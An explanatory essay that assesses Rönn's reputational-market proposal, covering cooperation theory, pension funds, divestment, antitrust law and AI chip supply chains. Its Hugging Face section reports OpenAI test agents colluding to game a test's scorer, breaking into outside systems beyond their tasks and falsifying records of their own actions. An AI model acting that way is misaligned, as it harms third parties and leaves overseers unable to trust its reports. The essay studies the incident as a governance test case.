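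*Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) extends the theory to projects with three or more parties, which are more like a supply chain. The norms that kept cooperation stable all required parties to help if everyone involved was in good standing and to stop if even one party wasn't. Sometimes the starting reputations determined whether cooperation survived or collapsed. Norms that give people a fair second chance can remove that danger. Rönn's score should do reasonably well here because it is a forecast, so a company's score could recover as soon as traders believed the company had changed.

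### The trouble with several markets

Most of these results assume that everyone agrees on who is good. In *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (2018), Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues dropped that assumption and let people misperceive what others did. Most of the eight norms that theorists had identified as best at sustaining cooperation were no longer stable.

Rönn would like several markets to compete, and they could easily disagree. One market might give a shipping company a low score while another gives it a high one. A retailer that follows the second market keeps using the shipper. Followers of the first market see the retailer trading with a low scorer and stop dealing with the retailer. Followers of the second market think the retailer has been shunned for no reason, so they believe those who shunned it deserve punishment too.

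Kessinger and colleagues modelled a population divided into groups that each kept their own record of reputations. Under Stern Judging, cooperation fell from 93 per cent with one group to 71 per cent with two. It fell further with three or more, and eventually defectors could take over. Simple Standing sustained cooperation with any number of groups, but it does so by letting people deal with bad parties without harming their own reputations. To get the same protection, Rönn would have to give up the contagion rule.

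The groups in the model made their mistakes independently, but markets would share much of the same evidence. Market scores are also finer than just good or bad, and *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* finds that finer scores can help when views differ. Neither point addresses disagreement between markets that weight values differently.

One solution is to have a single market. That market would set the weight of carbon relative to health for the whole economy, though, and Rönn turned to markets partly to avoid a central judge of that kind. According to *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation* (2024), an institution that broadcasts agreed reputations can bring cooperation close to 100 per cent if mistakes are rare. Competition might also produce a single market without such an institution. In Kessinger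 and colleagues' model, when two groups used the same norm, the larger one usually absorbed the smaller, because its members agreed with more of the people they met.

### Pension funds as the anchor

Rönn would prefer to anchor the system in pension funds. He told Rutt that someone managing money for a pension due in 30 years should make sure there will still be a world to spend it in. He writes that pension funds in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, manage $51 trillion, probably about half the world's total. He also says they are the main reason that investors managing 90 per cent of the world's managed assets have committed to the UN-backed Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI).

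The $51 trillion figure was about right when he wrote. The OECD's *Pension Markets in Focus* gives $48.1 trillion for the end of 2022 in its 2023 edition and $53.1 trillion for the end of 2023 in its 2024 edition. By the end of 2025 the total had reached $70.3 trillion, as IPE reported from the OECD's preliminary data. The 90 per cent figure is harder to check. PRI's podcast *The Responsibility of Investing* puts its members' assets at over $128 trillion but doesn't give their share of the world's assets.

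Signing the principles commits an investor to consider environmental and social issues, but not to avoid any particular company. The signatories' reasons also matter, because an anchor has to care about harm even when it is profitable. In the PRI's analysis of reports from 4,327 signatories, described in Sustainable Investor's *AUM in Action*, financial importance was behind 67 per cent of their reasons for acting on sustainability outcomes, and regulatory risk was behind just under half. Investors with those motives would respond to a score that predicted lawsuits or new taxes, but would have much less reason to respond to one that predicted harm to people who can't sue.

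Asset owners, such as pension funds and insurers, are a small part of the PRI's total. Those that reported in 2025 held $15.6 trillion, according to the PRI, and about 90 per cent of them paid outside managers to run at least some of their money. Pension funds made up 43 per cent of the 380 owners that reported in full.

Pension funds don't act as a single investor either. If a fund holds 1 per cent of the world's pension savings, and shunning a polluter costs its savers $10 million but prevents $100 million of damage to savers everywhere, its own savers get only $1 million of that benefit. Pension funds therefore face the same trap as the fishing firms. Many of them also don't decide alone where the money goes. In defined-contribution plans, savers bear the investment risk and often choose among funds. Chief Investment Officer's *Global Pension Assets Reached $68.3T in 2025* reports that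 these plans hold 63 per cent of pension assets in the 22 largest markets, up from 41 per cent two decades ago.

### Does it hurt a company when investors leave?

When a fund sells its shares in an oil company, someone else buys them, and the company's cash doesn't change. The sale can hurt the company if it lowers the share price, because raising new money then becomes more expensive. *The Impact of Impact Investing* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2025) estimates the size of this increase, assuming that socially conscious investors hold just under 2 per cent of the US stock market and avoid about a quarter of companies. The avoided companies' shares move closely with the rest of the market, so other investors readily buy them.

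Berk and van Binsbergen's estimate is 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 per cent, which is $44,000 a year on $1 billion of capital. Socially conscious investors would need over 80 per cent of the market to have a significant effect. Berk and van Binsbergen also found that joining or leaving the index behind the world's largest social index fund had little effect on companies' share prices. An earlier version of the estimate used a trade group's much more generous count of ethical money and still got only 8 basis points, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Why Divestment Doesn’t Hurt “Dirty” Companies*.

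Advisor Perspectives' *The Dubious Financial Impact of Impact Investing* (2022) cites contrary evidence from a 2019 study, which found that when a company's ESG characteristics were one standard deviation worse, its expected return was 13 basis points a month higher, or about 1.6 percentage points a year. That would be a serious cost for a company raising money. But this is a correlation, and investors may demand a higher return from such companies because they expect fines and lawsuits. Berk and van Binsbergen's figure is a better guide to how much an investor boycott would add to a company's cost of capital.

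Their result depends on how easily others can replace those who leave. Shareholders are very easy to replace because others can buy their shares, but the only maker of a specialised machine is not. Rönn therefore looks for "governance nodes", the suppliers or investors whose refusal could stop a project. The rule has a better chance with such a supplier than with shareholders, but Rönn relies on shareholders to make the supplier care.

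Berk and van Binsbergen recommend that socially conscious investors buy shares in harmful companies and use the votes to change them, which takes less money than a boycott. The contagion rule would penalize a fund that bought a tenth of BigOil to force it to clean up, because the fund would be doing business with a low scorer. Rönn could exempt investors who are trying to reform a company, but any investor in BigOil could then claim to be doing that.

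### Where pressure passes between companies already

Rönn's best precedent is carbon accounting. A company's "Scope 3" emissions are those of its value chain, including its suppliers, so a company that promises to reach net zero has to get its suppliers to cut their emissions too. Normative, which Rönn co-founded, runs a Carbon Network in which clients invite suppliers to manage their emissions on its platform. Rönn writes that clients have invited an average of 19 suppliers each since it launched in late 2023, and that thousands of companies are now working to cut emissions as a result.

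This shows that large customers can get suppliers' attention. But the figure of 19 comes from the founder and measures invitations, not cuts in emissions. Asking a supplier to join a platform is also much easier than refusing to buy from it.

*Order without Law* (Przepiorka, Norbutas and Corten, 2017) gives stronger evidence that reputation can work without a government behind it. It studies sales on an online market for illegal drugs, where encryption hides people's identities and a cheated buyer can't go to court. Such markets often hold the buyer's payment until the goods arrive, so ratings aren't the only protection. Even so, sellers with better ratings charged higher prices and sold faster than sellers with bad ratings or none.

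Buyers in that market read the ratings to protect themselves, since someone who ignores a bad rating may lose their money. But a refinery that ignores BigOil's score still gets its oil, and the harm falls on people who live near the wells. The drug ratings didn't cover that kind of harm either, so a dealer who promptly delivered what the buyer ordered could earn top ratings even if the drugs killed people.

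### The retreat of the climate alliances

Banks and investors have tried to act together on climate change, with discouraging results. Members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance promised to align their lending with net-zero emissions by 2050. The six largest US banks left between December 2024 and January 2025, as Republican politicians attacked such alliances. Several big banks elsewhere followed, and the alliance closed in October 2025. This looks much like the tipping point in the pump example, since each departure made it easier for the next bank to leave.

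The Net Zero Asset Managers initiative suspended its work in January 2025, days after BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left. Brunel Pension Partnership's *Asset Owner Statement on Net Zero Asset Managers (NZAM) reaches 50+ signatories* records that some of the managers' clients, asset owners with $3.7 trillion, supported continued membership. That sum equals about 5 per cent of the OECD's pension assets. The United States accounts for 71 per cent of the money in OECD pension plans, according to the OECD's *Assets earmarked for retirement*, so most of the pension money Rönn's proposal relies on is in the country where the political resistance has been strongest.

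The European Union has also scaled back its 2024 due diligence directive, which required large companies to look for and deal with harm in their supply chains. In December 2025, EU lawmakers agreed to limit the directive to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, up from 1,000 employees and €450 million, and to drop the duty to adopt a climate transition plan. They also narrowed sustainability-reporting rules and gave smaller suppliers a right to refuse some requests for information. Forecasters would have used much of that information to score suppliers.

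### When a boycott breaks the law

Competition law generally lets a company choose its customers, but it restricts agreements between companies to boycott someone. The boycott in the 1941 American case *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. FTC* was uncomfortably close to Rönn's scheme. To stop other manufacturers from copying their designs, dress designers agreed not to sell to shops that stocked the copies, and they circulated the names of shops that wouldn't cooperate. The Supreme Court ruled that the boycott was illegal, even if the copying was wrong.

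A supplier that reads a public score and decides alone to drop BigOil would face much less legal risk. But in Rönn's own example, from the chip industry, one company presses another to drop a customer, and the two eventually reach an agreement. American courts treat such an agreement between a company and its supplier more leniently than one between competitors. Pension funds that agreed on a minimum score would run a greater risk, and an anchor needs them to act together.

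Investors already face this kind of lawsuit. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had used their shareholdings to reduce coal production. In August 2025, a federal judge allowed most of the case to go ahead. Even if the investors win, a pension fund's lawyers would have reason to advise the fund against taking part in a joint boycott.

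### Readers' doubts and Rönn's business interests

Several readers who liked Rönn's account of the problem doubted his solutions. In a Goodreads review of his book, Hampus Jakobsson wrote that he loved much of it but didn't believe in the proposed solutions, and admitted he had no better ones. David Wood, also on Goodreads, thought the solutions were probably not enough in their present form, but he valued the discussion they would start and suggested combining reputation markets with control from above. A less friendly reviewer there suspected that the book was marketing for Rönn's "good boy certification software".

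Rönn has a commercial interest, because his company, Normative, gains potential customers whenever a large company presses its suppliers to report emissions. He mentions Normative openly when he describes the Carbon Network. His interest is a good reason to want independent figures on whether the invited suppliers emit less, though it doesn't make his argument wrong.

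## Could it slow the race between AI developers?

Rönn's main example of the contagion rule is an invented AI developer, Irresponsible AI Inc. Its entire safety team resigns, and journalists report that it rushed its latest model to market without adequate testing. Forecasters think the company will probably enable a terrorist attack within a year, so its score falls. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes its chips, fears for its own score and its supply of machines from the Dutch company ASML. ASML fears that pension funds will stop financing its next machines, so it presses TSMC to drop Irresponsible AI. TSMC agrees, and the developer has to change its practices or lose to competitors that can still get chips.

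Developers have a reason to race even if they fear the result. On Clearer Thinking, Rönn said that the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement comparing the risk from AI to the risks from nuclear weapons and pandemics. None of them signed an open letter from around the same time that called for a pause. A company that paused alone would lose money and staff to the others, and each company's leaders could tell themselves that theirs ought to win.

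### What each company would need to know, want and do

Rönn's written version of the chain leaves out some companies. TSMC mostly makes chips for designers such as Nvidia, which sell them on, and many AI developers rent their chips from cloud companies such as Oracle. A fuller chain looks like this:

| Party | What it must know | Why it would act | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | The developer's score | Nvidia might withhold chips | End the rental |
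| Nvidia | Which cloud companies serve the developer | TSMC might refuse its orders | Withhold chips |
| TSMC | Where Nvidia's chips end up | ASML might withhold machines | Refuse Nvidia's orders |
| ASML | Whether TSMC still supplies Nvidia | Pension funds might leave | Withhold machines and repairs |
| Pension funds | ASML's score | Their savers care about the harm | Sell their shares or refuse new money |

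If a tenth of the effect passed on at each step, the developer's record would affect ASML's score only a ten-thousandth as much as its own, and few pension funds would notice. For them to notice, a much larger share would have to pass on, but that would also lower the scores of companies only distantly connected to the developer.

The link between ASML and the pension funds looks weakest. ASML is highly profitable and spends billions of euros buying back its own shares, so it hardly depends on pension funds for new money. TSMC is also one of ASML's biggest customers, so ASML would lose a great deal by carrying out its threat, and TSMC knows this.

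Under pressure from the United States, the Dutch government has kept ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China. A supplier's refusal can therefore be a powerful tool, but ASML refused because it could not export the machines without a licence.

### Suppliers with a stake in their customers

Rönn told Clearer Thinking in 2025 that two companies designed more or less all the chips needed for advanced AI, that TSMC made them, and that TSMC relied on Dutch machines. He overstated the first point, because Google and Amazon design AI chips too. But they also rely on TSMC, so manufacturing outside China is still very concentrated.

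Concentration gives a supplier power over its customers, but it can also make the supplier depend on them. Asianet Newsable reports that Oracle had $523 billion of contracted future sales at the end of November 2025, including $300 billion from OpenAI. Oracle would lose 57 per cent of its order book if it dropped OpenAI. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI would be its largest in any company, but he also said an earlier agreement between them was "never a commitment".

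In the pump example, the manufacturer would give up $2 million a year by dropping BigOil. Oracle and Nvidia would give up billions, so their other partners would have to threaten far larger losses. A supplier that has invested in a developer would also lose part of its investment by cutting off the developer's chips.

### Fewer chips, or the same chips for someone else?

Suppose TSMC makes enough chips for ten equally large developers and stops supplying the worst one. The other nine will buy the spare chips and can train bigger models sooner. Removing the worst developer may make the world safer, but it doesn't slow the race.

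Slowing the race would take a rule that applied to every developer, such as refusing chips to any with more than a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a year. If every leading developer were above that limit, chip suppliers would have to turn away most of their AI business at once. If suppliers dropped only the worst-scoring developer, a developer could keep its supply by being slightly less dangerous than one rival.

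The score could still slow the race indirectly by making caution less costly. Suppose three more months of testing would cost a developer $1 billion in sales. Today, it would probably skip the tests. If the tests raised its score enough to secure chips worth $2 billion in extra profit, it would run them, and so would its competitors. This is the most plausible way for Rönn's scheme to work, but developers would have to believe the threat of losing chips.

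### China's separate chain

A Chinese developer that uses chips designed by Huawei and made in China would lose nothing if TSMC shunned it. In December 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for one of its models.

China is still far behind in total computing power. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones are less energy-efficient. Chinese chips would be a poor substitute for now, so losing access to TSMC would still hurt a developer trying to lead the race.

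But the more often suppliers use this power, the more reason others have to build a supply chain without them. Rönn said on Clearer Thinking that China was racing to build an independent chip industry because it had lost access to advanced AI chips. And if a score slowed only developers that depend on TSMC, the American government would probably see the score as helping China and press suppliers to ignore it.

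### A test case: the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then let outside researchers investigate. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

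The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, and some had tasks that were accidentally impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and together looked for ways to fool the program that scored the test. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

In June, an exchange could have opened a reputational market on the question "Will an AI agent run by OpenAI enter another organisation's computer systems without permission between 1 July and 31 December 2026?" The rules could have excluded tests that the other organisation had agreed to, and required confirmation from OpenAI or a named investigator. OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*, so the exchange could have paid out that day.

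METR's report would have settled bets on harder questions. It dates the start of the attack to 11 July and describes agents that joined even though they knew it was outside their assigned tasks. A second bet might have been on whether more than 100 agents would cooperate in such an attack. OpenAI's admission wouldn't have been enough to settle that bet, but METR's count of about 700 agents would have.

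A market would also have needed to wait for the facts before settling bets. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor dated 21 July, names Hugging Face as the victim. About a week later, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed the models broke into four accounts on four services. If an exchange had used the first reports to settle a bet on the number of services, it would have paid the wrong people.

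Even a correct answer might barely have changed OpenAI's score. According to the OECD's entry, the attackers stole no customer data, and nobody appears to have been hurt, so a score based on deaths and lost years of healthy life would have counted almost no harm. The break-in matters mostly as a warning about what more capable agents could do, and forecasters would have had to judge how much it raised that risk.

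### Could METR act as the referee?

METR had unusually good access, including more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents and about 1,300 records of their actions and reasoning. But OpenAI set the dates METR examined and could remove non-public information from the report. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted it. The investigation did not cover the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

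Some of the evidence was also unreliable. The agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7 per cent of the records it evaluated. The investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of its models. It said in a footnote that it had worried its report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this had influenced judgement calls about drafting, but it stood by its conclusions. If OpenAI's supply of chips had depended on those conclusions, OpenAI would have had a much stronger reason to keep METR out. A market would therefore need a referee with a right of access, which would probably have to come from a law or a contract signed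 before anything goes wrong.

Such a referee would also need time. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to establish whether an agent deceived people, whether particular training runs caused its behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. Such investigations could take weeks or months, so traders might wait a long time to be paid.

### Did anyone punish OpenAI?

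OpenAI paused parts of its AI development for two weeks, the first time it had done so over safety. But it told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had also rated an unreleased model, Astra, a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and it had committed in its own policy to pausing at that level.

Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, put the incident's cost to OpenAI in the millions of dollars. That is very little for a company with a $300 billion contract with a single supplier.

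Nvidia's response was mixed. It formed a safety alliance with 36 other companies and left OpenAI out, according to Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited*. The alliance didn't include Anthropic or Google either, so OpenAI's exclusion may not have been a snub. The newsletter The Neural Frontier reported OpenAI's slowdown in the same issue as Nvidia's backing of up to $105 billion for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio. With that much at stake, Nvidia has good reason to keep supplying chips.

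Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wanted OpenAI to provide $100 million worth of computing power in response to the attack on his company. Under Rönn's rule, accepting it might have lowered Hugging Face's own score, so the rule would need an exception for compensation.

No supplier, investor or large customer appears to have cut OpenAI off or publicly changed its terms because of the break-in. This doesn't refute Rönn, since no company faced a penalty for continuing to do business with OpenAI. But everyone in the industry knew what had happened, so *q*, the chance of knowing a company's reputation, was close to 1, and that knowledge alone wasn't enough to make them act.

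### Existing grades for AI developers

Some organisations already publish judgements of AI developers. The best-known is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. For the December 2025 edition, independent experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in areas such as risk assessment, current harms and governance. They used public documents and the companies' answers to a survey.

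Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five, including Meta, DeepSeek and Elon Musk's xAI, got a D or D−. No company scored higher than a D for "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling AI that could threaten humanity. The index differs from Rönn's score because its experts grade what companies do and publish, and those experts lose nothing if a company they graded highly later causes a disaster.

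The grades didn't deter investors. In January 2026, a month after receiving a D, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion from investors including Nvidia. They may have read the index and decided that the money was worth more than the risk to their reputation, or they may never have looked at it. Either would have been rational, because the index had no contagion rule.

A supplier that wanted to act on the grades would have to decide whether to rank AI developers against each other or hold each one to a fixed limit. Anthropic shares the highest grade in the index, but a company can be safer than its competitors and still be too dangerous.

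### Insurers as enforcers

Philip Moreira Tomei, Rupal Jain and Matija Franklin propose a less ambitious use of markets in *AI Governance through Markets* (2025). They want insurance, auditing, procurement and investors' due diligence to turn AI risks into financial ones. An insurer could charge a careless developer more, and an auditor could check the developer's account of its safety work. Large customers could make good practice a condition of purchase, and investors could examine the risks before investing. They argue for standard disclosures to make this possible, and they don't think markets can protect society without regulation.

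An insurer has a motive that most companies in Rönn's chain lack, because it pays if something goes wrong. Suppose a developer has a 2 per cent chance each year of causing damage that would cost its insurer $50 million. A fair premium would be $1 million, ignoring the insurer's costs and profit. If better testing halved the chance, the premium would fall by $500,000, even if nobody cared about a score.

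So far, insurers have been wary. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* describes exclusions for AI in ordinary policies and new specialist policies that cover between $2 million and $50 million. Even the largest of these policies would have covered only half of what Delangue asked for. After the break-in, the law firm Browne Jacobson warned in *When AI goes off-script* (2026) that some policyholders might face restricted cover, exclusions or much higher premiums. This puts pressure on companies, though much of it may fall on those that use AI rather than those that develop it.

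Insurers also face a version of Rönn's attribution problem. In the Hugging Face case, no outsider directed the attack and the agents used no malicious code in the usual sense. According to Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage*, this may not clearly meet the definitions in existing policies. Insurers can rewrite their policies, but the limit on payouts is harder to fix. If an AI caused $1 trillion of damage and the policy covered $50 million, the insurer would pay 0.005 per cent of the loss, so it would have little reason to charge more for that risk than for an equally likely loss of $50 million.

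### Scoring states

Rönn writes that a reputational market could score any type of entity, but he develops the idea almost entirely for companies. It would be harder to apply to states. Companies pay taxes to their governments, so a strict contagion rule would lower the score of every company in a low-scoring country. Exempting taxes from the rule would leave the state's main source of money untouched. A government could also order its companies to ignore the scores, or ban the market.

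Rutt's plan for open inspection, backed by a total cut-off of trade, would give states a simpler test. He said on The Jim Rutt Show that visitors could take photographs anywhere outside private homes and would have the right to publish what they found.

Rutt's test has a clear advantage over a forecast. If Russia refused to let a visitor into a factory in the Urals, the refusal would break the rules, so nobody would have to prove what was inside. The test would work less well for AI, because a visitor to a data centre would see rows of chips but couldn't tell whether they were being used to answer customers' questions or to train a dangerous model.

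The sanctions would also be expensive for the countries that imposed them. A country that sells $100 billion of goods a year to the offender would lose all those sales, and if the country is small, its withdrawal might barely affect the offender. It would do better to keep trading while others enforced the agreement. Rutt acknowledged that states would be tempted to defect, which is the problem the sanctions were meant to solve.

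### From a consortium to a near-catastrophe

In his 2024 summary, Rönn was hopeful that the United States and China would have to cooperate. The US and its allies dominate the design and manufacture of advanced chips, while China and its allies control most of the minerals and raw materials needed to make them. He expected that each side might first use its advantage against the other, but that needing both chips and raw materials would then push them to negotiate. Eventually they might form a multinational consortium to build AGI (AI with broadly human-level abilities).

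The first part of this has happened. In October 2025, China announced broad restrictions on exports of rare-earth minerals, and within weeks China and the United States agreed to a truce that suspended them for a year. Mutual dependence led the two governments to negotiate, but the talks were about trade, and no AI consortium followed.

By September 2025, Rönn sounded less hopeful. He told Clearer Thinking that the incentives for a completely different approach to AI would probably come only from a close call with a major catastrophe. He compared such a close call to the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war and then agreed to withdraw missiles from Turkey and Cuba.

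The two views could both be right if mutual dependence makes a deal possible and a scare makes it urgent. But China's effort to build its own chips would weaken that dependence over time. The second view is also a problem for reputational markets, which are meant to make people act on a forecast before the disaster. If governments act only after a near miss, a published probability won't be enough to make them act sooner.

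### Knowing where the chips are

Rönn's company, Lucid Computing, works on a smaller part of the problem. Ideally, he would like chips that block the training of an AI model unless there is proof that it is safe. He admits that this isn't realistic yet, partly because nobody can predict exactly what a large neural network will do. Lucid therefore began by checking where chips are, so that governments can enforce export controls.

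Timing a chip's reply can show how far away the chip could be, because no signal travels faster than light, about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. Suppose a computer in Frankfurt sends a chip a fresh random number, and the chip returns it with a signature that only that chip can produce. If the reply arrives within four thousandths of a second, the chip must be within 600 kilometres, because the signal had to go there and back. A reply from Beijing would take at least 52 thousandths. A slow connection can make a chip seem further away than it is, but never closer. Using several computers in different places can narrow down the area.

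The check depends on keeping the chip's secret signing key inside the chip. If smugglers could copy the key to a device in Frankfurt, they could move the chip to Beijing and still pass the check. MATS's *Lucid Computing*, which describes a research programme that Rönn helps to supervise, invites researchers to study what an attacker with physical access to a machine could do. The programme also covers ways to prove which AI model ran on which hardware without revealing the model.

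Lucid closed a $13 million seed round on 4 November 2026, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026). The French property-media group Acheter-Louer.fr invested $249,992 for 0.24 per cent of the company, which implies a value of about $104 million. The round will help pay for a computing cluster to test verification methods, and for first installations with AI developers, data-centre operators and public bodies.

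These checks could supply some of the traceability that Rönn's chain lacks. Nvidia could learn that a chip it sold to a cloud company in Germany was still there, and a record of the model that ran on it could help an investigator after an attack. But Lucid can check only chips that their owners have registered, so it would miss a hidden cluster. Nvidia also can't tell from the chip's location whether the developer renting it is reckless. Export controls don't require that judgement, because a government can ban exports of advanced chips to certain countries. Lucid can therefore sell its checks without waiting for a reputational market.
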